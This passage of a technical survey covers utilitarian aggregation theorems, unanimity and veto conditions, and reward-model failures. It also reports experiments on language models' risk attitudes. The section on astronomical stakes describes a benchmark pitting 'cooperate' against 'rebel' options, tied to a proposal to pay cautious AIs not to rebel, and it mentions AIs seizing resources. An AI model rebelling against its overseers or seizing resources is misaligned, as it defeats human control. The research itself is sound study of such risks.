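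Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people who each receive a piece of fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Set the AI's utility to 0 when both get coconuts, and compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

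Suppose one coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and nothing on tails. A second toss gives only Ann her apple on heads, and only Bob his strawberry on tails. Each person has the same even chance of fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent between them, and the AI must be too. If everyone's utility for giving out nothing is zero, the AI's utility for giving out both fruits is therefore the sum of its utilities for giving out each one alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, Bob is indifferent, so the AI has to follow Ann's ranking, and its utility is a multiple of hers. The same holds for Bob, so the AI's total utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. If people share one outcome, such as a new road, their prizes can't vary separately, but Farkas' lemma gives the same formula.

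### What fixes the weights

Once we choose a scale for each person's utility, the AI's preferences determine the weights, provided that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Unanimity itself hardly restricts the weights. An AI that gives Ann a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of zero satisfies the weak axiom, and one that gives everyone else a weight of a billionth instead also satisfies the strong axiom.

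The weights also depend on the utility scales. If we double Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the AI's preferences stay the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to build the weights into the scales, so that the AI maximises an unweighted sum, but this doesn't show that the AI treats people equally. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales measure something beyond each person's own choices.

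One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to assign 0 to each person's worst available option and 1 to their best. Suppose that for each person there is an option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. The AI's utility for that option is then the person's weight plus a constant, so an AI that is indifferent between all such options weights everyone equally. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) calls these options polar and uses them to derive equal weights. But this scale gives someone with a mild preference between two films the same range as someone who would be traumatised by one of them.

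*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Under the theorem, such an AI maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so whoever builds the AI has to choose them, and that choice is most of the political question.

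### Unanimity about one fallback

Now suppose unanimity applies only to comparisons with a fallback f. Set everyone's utility for f to zero, including the AI's. The condition is that if a lottery's expected utility is zero or less for every person, it is zero or less for the AI. With finitely many outcomes, this holds exactly when there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

v(x) ≤ λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x) for every outcome x.

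The proof is the same as for a single human, except that Farkas' lemma is applied with one inequality for each person. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the AI's utility equals a weighted sum of the people's utilities, while this version implies only that it is at most such a sum. The AI can be more cautious than any weighted sum, and it can rank the outcomes that everyone prefers to the fallback in any order.

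Suppose Ann and Bob own a building with room for one project on its roof. An AI can order a project or leave the roof unchanged, which is the fallback. The table gives utilities for Ann, Bob and two possible AIs. For each outcome, one AI's utility is the sum of Ann's and Bob's, and the other's is the lower of the two.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Adding AI | Lower-value AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
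| Terrace | 8 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| Workshop | −3 | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Botched work | −10 | −10 | −20 | −10 |

The AI that adds Ann's and Bob's utilities satisfies unanimity with both multipliers at 1. It will build the terrace, although Bob would rather leave the roof alone. It would also accept a gamble with a 75% chance of solar panels and a 25% chance of botched work, which is worth 2 to Ann and −1 to Bob. Both choices are consistent with unanimity because Ann prefers them to leaving the roof alone.

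Unanimity does forbid some acts. Suppose another AI has the same utilities as the adding AI, except that it values botched work at −5. It would value an even chance of solar panels or botched work at 1.5, and so accept the gamble. Ann values the same gamble at −2 and Bob at −4, so this AI violates unanimity by accepting a gamble they would both refuse.

### When one objection is enough

Under the veto reading, the AI must weakly prefer the fallback whenever any one person does. This is the single-human fallback condition applied to each person separately, so it holds exactly when each person i has a number λᵢ ≥ 0 with

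v(x) ≤ λᵢuᵢ(x) for every outcome x.

The AI's utility now has to lie below a multiple of Ann's and below a multiple of Bob's. Bob's utility for the terrace is negative, so under the veto the AI's can't be positive, though unanimity allowed it to be. The lower-value AI meets the condition. It builds solar panels if they are certain but, like Bob, refuses the 75% gamble.

The veto also makes an expected-utility AI refuse some gambles that everybody wants. A coin toss between the terrace and the workshop is worth 2.5 to both Ann and Bob. But Bob's veto keeps the AI's utility for the terrace at zero or below, and Ann's does the same for the workshop, so the AI can't strictly prefer the toss to the fallback. The refusal has some merit, because whichever way the coin lands, one owner will wish the AI had left the roof alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept unanimity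 for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

Giving people a veto in favour of every sure outcome would leave the AI with almost no preferences. Ann prefers the terrace to the workshop and Bob prefers the workshop, so the AI must be indifferent between them. By Pratt's theorem, its utility must also be a weakly increasing concave function of Ann's. This function is flat from −3, her utility for the workshop, to 8, her utility for the terrace. The AI is therefore indifferent among all outcomes except botched work. It is even indifferent between solar panels and no change, although both owners prefer the panels.

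The two readings differ more as the group grows. Among a million people, someone will object to nearly any change, so an AI bound by vetoes would rarely leave the fallback. Unanimity would hardly constrain the AI, because almost every risk appeals to somebody.

### Unanimity that nearly holds

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the AI never breaks unanimity. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows violations up to a limit ε. If everyone finds p at least as good as q, the AI's expected utility can be lower for p than for q by at most ε. Nascimento proves that the AI meets this condition exactly when its utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utilities, with non-negative weights, plus a constant.

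If the AI's utility function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of people's utility functions, it violates unanimity by at most ε. This is because a weighted sum respects unanimity, and an error of up to ε/2 on each of two lotteries shifts the comparison between them by at most ε. Proving the converse requires a minimax theorem. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from the AI's utility function to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation.

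For example, suppose Ann wants a road and Bob doesn't, and neither cares which of two parks the town gets if there is no road. An AI gives the road utility 0, the first park 0.9 and the second 1. It violates unanimity by 0.1, because it values the second park 0.1 more than the first while both people are indifferent between them. The nearest weighted sum gives the road 0.05 and each park 0.95, so it differs from the AI's utility by 0.05 on each option. If the AI valued the first park at 0, the violation would be 1, the full range of the AI's utility, and the theorem would be uninformative.

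The limit ε is in units of the AI's utility, so its size means little until we fix the scale of that utility. Nascimento also shows that the obvious approximate form of the strong axiom doesn't guarantee everyone a positive weight. That guarantee requires a more demanding axiom about sequences of lotteries.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%. They want to bet $10 against each other on rain, and each will pay a bookmaker $1. If each of them values every dollar equally, each expects to gain $5, so they unanimously prefer the bet. But together they lose $2 whether or not it rains, so an AI that weights their dollars equally would refuse the bet regardless of its forecast.

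*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a planner who respects unanimity must follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's if people consider several probability distributions, their tastes are diverse enough, and no distribution is among the most plausible for everyone. This holds even if their beliefs differ only slightly. An AI that serves people with different beliefs therefore has a reason to go against a unanimous preference when people share it only because of conflicting forecasts.

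### People who reserve judgement

Unanimity also doesn't apply when some people can't compare the options. If Ann prefers policy B to policy A and Bob can't compare them, they don't unanimously prefer B, but neither of them finds A at least as good as B. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose an axiom for such cases called Pareto*. It requires that if no individual finds p at least as good as q, the planner doesn't either. When everyone's preferences are complete, this is the strict version of unanimity.

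In their model, each person has a set of utility functions, as in the previous section, and so does the planner. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon had shown in 2015 that under ordinary unanimity, each of the planner's functions is a weighted sum of functions taken one from each person. Kurata and Nakamura prove the converse kind of result for Pareto*. For every way of taking one function from each person, the planner's set must contain some weighted sum of them. (They assume that there are two outcomes that every function of every person ranks in the same strict order.)

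Unlike Pareto*, ordinary unanimity therefore lets the planner discard some of people's doubts. Suppose Ann and Bob each waver between √x and ln(1 + x) as the value of x dollars, so neither can compare a sure $15 with an even chance of $100 or nothing. Under ordinary unanimity, an AI could use √x alone and take the bet. Under Pareto*, the AI must also find the two options incomparable, so its preferences can't be complete. If it has to choose anyway, the axiom doesn't determine which option it should take.

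Kurata and Nakamura also study a weaker axiom, Non-Reversal, under which the planner must not weakly prefer q to p when everyone strictly prefers p to q. The axiom requires only that one of the planner's utility functions be a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each person.

### Without independence

Suppose first that the people maximise expected utility but the AI need not satisfy independence. Unanimity still makes the AI's ranking depend only on each person's expected utility, and if one lottery is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, the AI can't rank it lower. But the AI no longer has to add up the expected utilities. It could rank lotteries by the lowest expected utility any person gets.

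In the example of the roof, such an AI values the terrace and the workshop at −3 each and the coin toss between them at 2.5. It leaves the fallback exactly when both owners want it to, which no expected-utility AI can do here. But this violates independence, since the AI prefers a mixture of two equally bad options to either one. Some critics of Harsanyi think a planner should have preferences like this. In a well-known example from Peter Diamond, whom Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite, two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, and tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright.

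If the people violate independence, an expected-utility AI may be unable to respect even their unanimous preferences. For example, if everyone has the two Allais preferences, no expected-utility AI can match both.

Giving up independence allows rules other than a weighted sum of utilities, but other assumptions can still lead a planner to add utilities. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem to populations of varying size without assuming expected utility for individuals or society. It derives the sum from two dominance principles instead, one across the possible states of the world and one across individuals.

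### Unanimity in learned reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores each response and learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method picks the reward function r that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the sum of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all the comparisons. The resulting reward function can violate unanimity.

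Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describes how unanimity can fail when rewards are linear, meaning that both the voters and the reward model score each response by a weighted sum of its features. A reward model trained with Bradley–Terry, or with any of a family of similar loss functions, can then give response B a higher reward than response A even when every voter prefers A. It can also contradict a ranking that a majority of voters supports on every pair of responses.

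By Harsanyi's theorem, a linear reward respects unanimity over all possible responses exactly when its feature weights are a non-negative combination of the voters' feature weights. Minimising the loss doesn't guarantee such weights, so the learned reward can violate unanimity.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using an example with one voter and a reward whose weights have a fixed overall size. Suppose the voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

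| Response | Features | Voter's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The voter prefers C to B, but the learned reward reverses them. Response A is far from the other two, so the loss falls most when nearly all the weight goes to the first feature, which separates A from both. Responses B and C are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. With several voters, the weights don't need an explicit limit, because disagreement limits them in the same way. When voters disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward increases the loss whichever response it favors.

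Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, as in training methods that judge a model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Without unanimity, a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. They consider unanimity more relevant for principles than for human raters, because a few principles will agree on a comparison far more often than many people will.

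Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. In their proofs, the voters agree on only one pair of responses, and the two responses in that pair have almost identical features. Fitting the reward function to the disputed pairs makes it give the higher reward to the response that every voter ranks lower in the agreed pair. A reward function that could set each response's value independently would avoid this, but it could not score a new response.

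Researchers have proposed three repairs:

- Micha describes a voting rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that fills a ranking from the top. It tries responses in order of how many majority contests they win, and accepts one only if a linear reward can put it there without breaking unanimity. The guarantee assumes that every voter's own ranking is linear.
- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, the learned reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict majorities. In the example above, B and C would no longer count for less than the other pairs.
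- Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's linear reward, and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity. This needs no assumptions about the voters or the choice of comparisons.

The corrections apply only to responses in the training data, so a deployed model scores new responses with the linear part alone, which may still violate unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalise the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences that records each annotator's choices, this produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

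## Measured agreement between people and language models

Researchers can test whether an AI meets the safe-option condition for a person by asking both to make the same choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Each choice has four possible results.

| | AI takes the sure amount | AI gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes the sure amount | Agreement | Violation of the safe-option condition |
| Person gambles | Over-caution | Agreement |

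The match rate, the share of questions on which the AI and the person choose alike, weights the two errors equally. Suppose a person takes the sure amount in 50 of 100 questions. An AI that always takes the sure amount and an AI that always gambles both have a match rate of 50%, but the first never violates the condition and the second violates it 50 times.

Researchers can also measure certainty equivalents by offering the person and the AI the same gamble against rising sure amounts and recording the amount at which each switches from the gamble. The AI meets the condition for that gamble if it switches at the same amount as the person or a lower one. Unlike a single choice, this method shows how far apart the two are and separates real disagreements from ties.

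Random variation complicates the count of disagreements. If a person and an AI each take the sure amount 70% of the time, independently, the AI gambles while the person takes the sure amount on 21% of questions, even though both are equally likely to gamble. Researchers therefore need to know how often people contradict their own earlier answers.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, count the two errors separately, but they compare language models to a fixed utility function rather than to a person. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compare an AI to individual people but report only match rates.

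### Whose preferences an AI follows

An AI may choose what a person wants because it has the same preferences or because it defers to the person. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, gives conditions under which choices reveal the difference. In the model, the person follows the Luce rule, choosing each option with a probability proportional to its value. With probability α, the AI follows the person's rule, and otherwise it follows a Luce rule with its own values. (These values describe how often an agent chooses each option, and are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.)

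Suppose a person values a savings account at 3, shares at 1 and cryptocurrency at 1. The AI values them at 1, 3 and 6, and it follows the person's values half the time and its own the other half. If only savings and shares are available, it chooses savings 75% of the time when following the person's values and 25% of the time when following its own, so overall it chooses each option half the time. When cryptocurrency is also available, the AI chooses savings 35% of the time, shares 25% and cryptocurrency 40%. It now favours savings over shares because it mostly picks cryptocurrency when following its own values, so most of its other choices follow the person's.

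Under a single Luce rule, adding an option never changes the ratio between the choice probabilities of two others. Suleymanov proves that the AI's ratios stay constant only if it always follows the person, never does, or has the same values as the person up to scale. If the ratios change, researchers who can observe both the person's choices and the AI's can recover α and both sets of values.

In the example, they would subtract α times the person's choice probabilities from the AI's. The remainder comes from the AI's own rule, so its ratio of savings to shares must be the same with and without cryptocurrency. The ratios are equal only when α is ½. The remainders are then 12.5% for savings and 37.5% for shares without cryptocurrency, and 5% and 15% with it, a ratio of 1 to 3 in both cases.

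If the AI's ratios are constant and its choices differ from the person's, it never defers to the person, and its choices reveal its own values. If its choices are identical to the person's, nobody can tell from them whether it shares the person's values or only defers. The difference matters if the AI later defers less, because an AI with very different values would then start making very different choices.

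When researchers see only the AI's choices, swapping the two sets of values and replacing α with 1 − α predicts the same behaviour. With at least four options, and leaving aside coincidental values, Suleymanov shows how to recover both sets of values, but not how to tell which set belongs to the person. This is a serious gap for the safe-option condition because, if one set is cautious and the other bold, the AI's own preferences could be either too cautious or too reckless for the person. Assuming that the AI follows the person more than half the time would identify the person's set, but this assumes part of what the researchers wanted to find out.

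### Past choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared two ways of telling an AI about a person's preferences. They ran the experiment online with adults in the United States between February and April 2026, and analysed the results of 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the AI. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, predicted the new choices once from the person's first 13 choices and once from the instructions. Some of the bonuses depended on the AI's choices, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

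| Type of question | Match rate from past choices | Match rate from instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |
| Easy (one lottery is clearly better or has a much higher average) | 99% | 95% |
| Allais-type | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 69% | 66% |

The same model matched 65% of choices when given no information about the person, so most of the agreement came from questions that people tend to answer alike. Giving it 13 of the person's past choices raised agreement by nine percentage points. Two choices from the hard questions, or two from the Allais-type questions, were enough to match the agreement reached with the written instructions. An expected-utility formula with one parameter for risk aversion, fitted to each person's first 13 choices, did as well as the language model, matching 75% of choices.

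The instructions did worse mostly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, the match rate rose to 73%. Claude's instructions also averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. For people who never violated expected utility in the first set of Allais-type questions, past choices did not do significantly better than instructions. Each additional violation lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more violations have preferences with more dimensions, which are harder to put into words.

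People were poor judges of which method served them better. Past choices gave the higher match rate for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When asked to pick one method for the AI to use, 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most (82%) picked a method that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked instructions expected, on average, that instructions would do better, and instructions did worse. Those who picked past choices were right on average but greatly overestimated the advantage.

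OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced similar results, except when the models had both kinds of information about a person and the two kinds pointed to different choices. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time, so two AIs with the same information about a person can choose differently for them.

The experiment gives little evidence about the safe-option condition. A 74% match rate could come from an AI that is over-cautious in every mismatch or one that gambles against the person's wishes in every mismatch. Also, six of the 13 scored questions offer no sure outcome, because Ellis and Huang replaced the certain prize in the Allais-type questions with a 95% chance of it.

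### How cautious the models are

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents for nine language models. Their basic question asks a model to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They offered sure amounts from 5 to 15, and asked the models to choose for themselves, for a human user whose preferences the models had to estimate, or for another AI. A risk-neutral model gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and is indifferent when it is 10, so if it takes the sure 10, its certainty equivalent is estimated at about 9.5.

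| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

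Opus 5, Gemini, Kimi, GLM and Llama were reliably more cautious for a human than for themselves. But no human answered the same questions, so the table doesn't show whether the models were cautious enough. A person with utility √x for x tokens would value the gamble at 5 tokens. All nine models would turn down a sure 7 tokens for this person and take the gamble, which violates the safe-option condition.

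Some models also became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, with equal probability, and varied that average from $10 to $10 million. At $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, and Opus 5 and Gemini valued the gamble at about 5% below its average. At $10 million, the discounts were about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15% for the other two. Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%, while Qwen3-8B's and Llama's valuations stayed within 4% of the average at every stake.

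A person with utility √x would value such a gamble at 6.7% below its average at every scale. For this person, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Gemini are too willing to gamble at $10 and too cautious at $10 million. A developer who tested them at only one of these scales would miss the other error.

Successive GPT models have moved towards risk neutrality. In the token gamble, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the average payoff and use it to choose. Their evidence is that older models came closer to risk neutrality when prompted to reason first or shown all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. This would also explain why most newer models give steadier answers. Opus 5 is an exception. Over repeated runs of one prompt, its certainty equivalent had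 a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.04 for the three other frontier models tested. The paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often. The researchers studied one such model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. It switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's average payoff rose above that amount, and it showed little of the human tendency to give losses more weight than gains. It was therefore close to satisfying the axioms but also close to risk-neutral, so it would violate the safe-option condition for anyone clearly more cautious than the model.

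Prompts could make this model more or less willing to gamble. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and when told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the sure amount was higher than the gamble's average payoff. Tak and colleagues also simulated emotions by changing the model's internal activations directly. The effects were smaller and less reliable, but more like those found in studies of people. For example, when the researchers simulated fear this way, the model's choices still depended somewhat on the size of the payoff.

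Training for good conduct can also make a model more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, the model can invest any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the amount invested and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times that amount. A risk-neutral investor would invest all $10. Some models did, while others invested little or nothing.

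Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2–8%, and the models stayed more cautious even when a prompt told them to enjoy risk. In forecasts based on transcripts of earnings calls, heavily trained models also underestimated how much companies would invest. These results are compatible with the trend towards risk neutrality, because Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with a retrained version of itself, while successive GPT models differ in many ways. The training makes violations of the safe-option condition less likely and over-caution more likely, but how often either occurs depends on the person the AI serves.

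Other studies compare models with a human standard. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with people in a matched experiment and with an agent that maximises average payoff. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others left the model to learn them from experience. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues described a person to the model and scored how well its choices fitted the caution expected of that person. The models did reasonably well in simple cases and worse in complex ones. Expectations about a type of person are easier to collect than people's actual choices, but an individual may not fit the type.

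### From $100 to astronomical stakes

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Their benchmark, RiskAverseOOD, allows training only on prizes up to $100 but tests across 98 orders of magnitude. Each question offers a "cooperate" option with a higher chance of a moderate prize and a "rebel" option with a lower chance of a much larger one. The names refer to Forethought's proposal that people could pay cautious AIs to cooperate. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B cooperated at astronomical stakes.

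| Training | Cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked answers) | 70% |
| Tie training (the same, with some questions whose best options are exactly tied) | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering (adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations) | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in larger and smaller Qwen models and in models from two other families. They also trained a reward model, which scored cautious reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. However, recognising good reasoning is easier than producing it. An earlier version of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reported 65% for supervised fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for direct preference optimisation, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

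The results show that training on small prizes can change a model's choices about vastly larger ones. Expected utility theory doesn't guarantee this, because preferences over amounts up to $100 don't determine preferences over larger amounts. But even the best models failed to cooperate in about 30% of cases, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe. The prizes were also just numbers in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it could seize such resources.

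A model may also score well by learning a simple rule. The benchmark's correct answers come from an exponential utility function with an Arrow–Pratt coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. Dhoot and colleagues print a question with two options:

- a 14% chance of losing $70,000, and otherwise a gain of $28,000;
- a 22% chance of losing $70,000, and otherwise a gain of $890,000.

With that coefficient, the loss matters so much more than either gain that the correct answer is the option with the lower chance of the loss. A model that always minimised the chance of the worst outcome would answer correctly without having learned the utility function.

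To detect such shortcuts, Dhoot and colleagues changed the format and added questions in which the correct answer is to gamble. They also tried a different kind of training. They put a first-person description of a cautious agent in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first did. This training used open-ended situations rather than menus of numerical gambles.

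When the format changed, the best Qwen models trained this way chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. Models trained on the benchmark often kept answering in its format when there was no menu, and committed the whole budget to the gamble. With two of Google's Gemma models, however, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. When trained on the description, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the target's switching point, which a test that counted only reckless choices would have missed.

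Even a perfect score would not mean agreement with a particular person. The benchmark's target agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38, so it would take the bet over a sure $30. The person from the opening example, who has utility √x, would take the $30. The target agent is less cautious than this person about even chances of winning less than about $240 and more cautious about larger prizes. It values an even chance of winning any amount, however large, at no more than $69.

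### Training models to be coherent

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train AIs. Under such a theorem, an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some objective, such as a utility function, explains them. A developer could invent choice problems, record the AI's answers and calculate a penalty for violating the axioms, without anyone having to say which answers were right. If the penalty is zero, some objective explains all the recorded answers, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be irrational.

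Andrews describes three penalties. The first, based on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, applies to probabilities. If an AI gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, here 0.05.

Another penalty, based on a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases at different prices, measures how far the AI's purchases are from maximising any utility function. Andrews reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, where 1 means full consistency, and did better than people in comparable experiments.

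The third penalty is the closest to choices between lotteries. The AI divides a budget between claims that pay in different circumstances, and a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the conditions under which a single set of probabilities and a concave utility function could explain its purchases. Suppose the AI buys 100 claims that pay if it rains and 60 that pay if it stays dry. The rain claims then become cheaper relative to the dry ones, and the AI buys 80 rain claims and 100 dry ones. No expected-utility agent of this kind would buy fewer rain claims and more dry ones after that change. The penalty is 0.2 because the conflict disappears if we ignore the 20% drop from 100 to 80 rain claims.

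None of these penalties makes an AI agree with a person. AIs with utilities x, √x and the fourth root of x can all have a penalty of zero, but they disagree about whether to take $30 or a bet that could win $100. Andrews acknowledges that a coherent AI can have terrible beliefs and goals, and proposes using the penalties alongside other training signals.

A coherence penalty would make it harder for an AI to agree with some people. An AI that copies someone with the Allais preferences violates independence, so a penalty based on expected utility would push it away from that person's choices. Andrews notes that weaker axioms would allow more kinds of preferences, including an aversion to unknown probabilities.

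A developer could instead pool the AI's choices with a person's and penalise the AI when the combined choices fail Fishburn's test. This would require human answers, which Andrews' method does not need, and it would penalise an over-cautious AI as well as a reckless one.

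## Whether an AI should match human caution or exceed it

An AI can meet the safe-option condition by being exactly as cautious as the person it serves or by refusing almost every gamble, so a developer needs some other reason to choose between them. Philosophers have argued for copying the user, for erring on the side of caution, and for considering the combined results when AIs make the same choice for many people. In June 2026 the research organisation Forethought proposed a different kind of caution, about what the AI could gain or lose for itself.

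### Copying the user's attitude

The case for copying human attitudes to risk is strongest when an AI represents its user, according to Clatterbuck and colleagues. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents that person if it takes chances they wouldn't take. People can also share responsibility for choices they recognise as their own, but they may disown choices far bolder or more timid than they would make.

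How much it matters that an AI copies human caution depends partly on why people are cautious. Suppose a cautious saver learns that an adviser put their retirement fund into a very risky investment, which paid off and left slightly more money than a safe one would have. A saver who is cautious only to end up with enough money has lost nothing, but one who minds having the money gambled at all would still object. If the saver would have preferred a sure return, the adviser broke the safe-option condition in both cases, because the condition compares options before anyone knows the result.

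A user's attitudes can also conflict. Someone who dislikes every short-term loss may also fear being poor in old age, and an AI that manages their savings can't match both attitudes. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that always choosing the safest investment makes a poor retirement more likely. They reprint an investment company's hypothetical figures for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grew to about $390,000 with a maximum loss of 14%, while an aggressive one grew to about $892,000 with a maximum loss of 44%.

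Some attitudes to risk are too reckless to copy. A self-driving car shouldn't imitate an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit, since other people bear much of the risk. Doctors also don't have to order every test a fearful patient wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore describe arrangements between copying the user fully and using a single fixed attitude. An AI could copy the user within limits, or start from a default and adjust it. A developer could also offer several travel assistants, some more cautious than others, and publish how many flights each one's users miss and how long they wait in airports.

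To copy a user's attitude to risk, an AI must also measure it well, which is hard. Hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones, and different ways of measuring the same person's attitude give inconsistent results. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that when a choice turns out badly, the AI could tell the user that this result had, say, a 20% chance, and ask whether to keep making such choices. The user's reply would reveal more about their attitude to risk than a rating of the result would, because the rating also reflects luck.

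Even a developer who wants an AI to match the user's caution has a reason to make it somewhat more cautious, because the developer may measure the user's preferences inaccurately. Suppose the developer estimates that a user values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of $5. An AI that uses this estimate has a 50% chance of valuing the bet more highly than the user does, which would break the safe-option condition for some sure amounts. To have a 95% chance of meeting the condition for this bet, the AI would have to value it at about $17.

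### When the user's attitude is unknown

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a cautious default, which Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss at length. Under her Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should assume that the person has the most risk-avoiding attitude that is reasonable. If the chooser knows that the person's attitude is different, they should use that attitude instead. When choosing for a group, they should defer to the most cautious of the members whose attitudes are reasonable.

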